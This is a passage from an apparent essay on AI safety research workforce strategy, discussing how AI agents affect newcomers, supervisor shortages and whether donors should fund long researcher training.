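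Independent researchers could gain the most from this, if they can afford the agents. MATS's interviewees offer some support for this view. Institutes currently prefer people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. In the *TASTE* experiment, AI models also did worse than experts at choosing between research proposals, so human judgement still matters for that task.

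AI agents could relieve the shortage of supervisors by answering newcomers' routine questions. They could also make it worse, because a newcomer with twenty agents produces far more results for a supervisor to check.

Newcomers have usually learned to judge research by running experiments and seeing which ones fail. If institutes stop paying them to do this, the field may have fewer supervisors in five years. Whether that matters depends on how soon AI can choose questions and check results as well as a senior researcher. A donor who expects this within five years has little reason to pay for a newcomer's long training, but one who expects it much later has good reason to start now. Either donor could fund a shorter trial in which a newcomer chooses a question, uses AI agents to investigate it, and defends the results to an experienced researcher.
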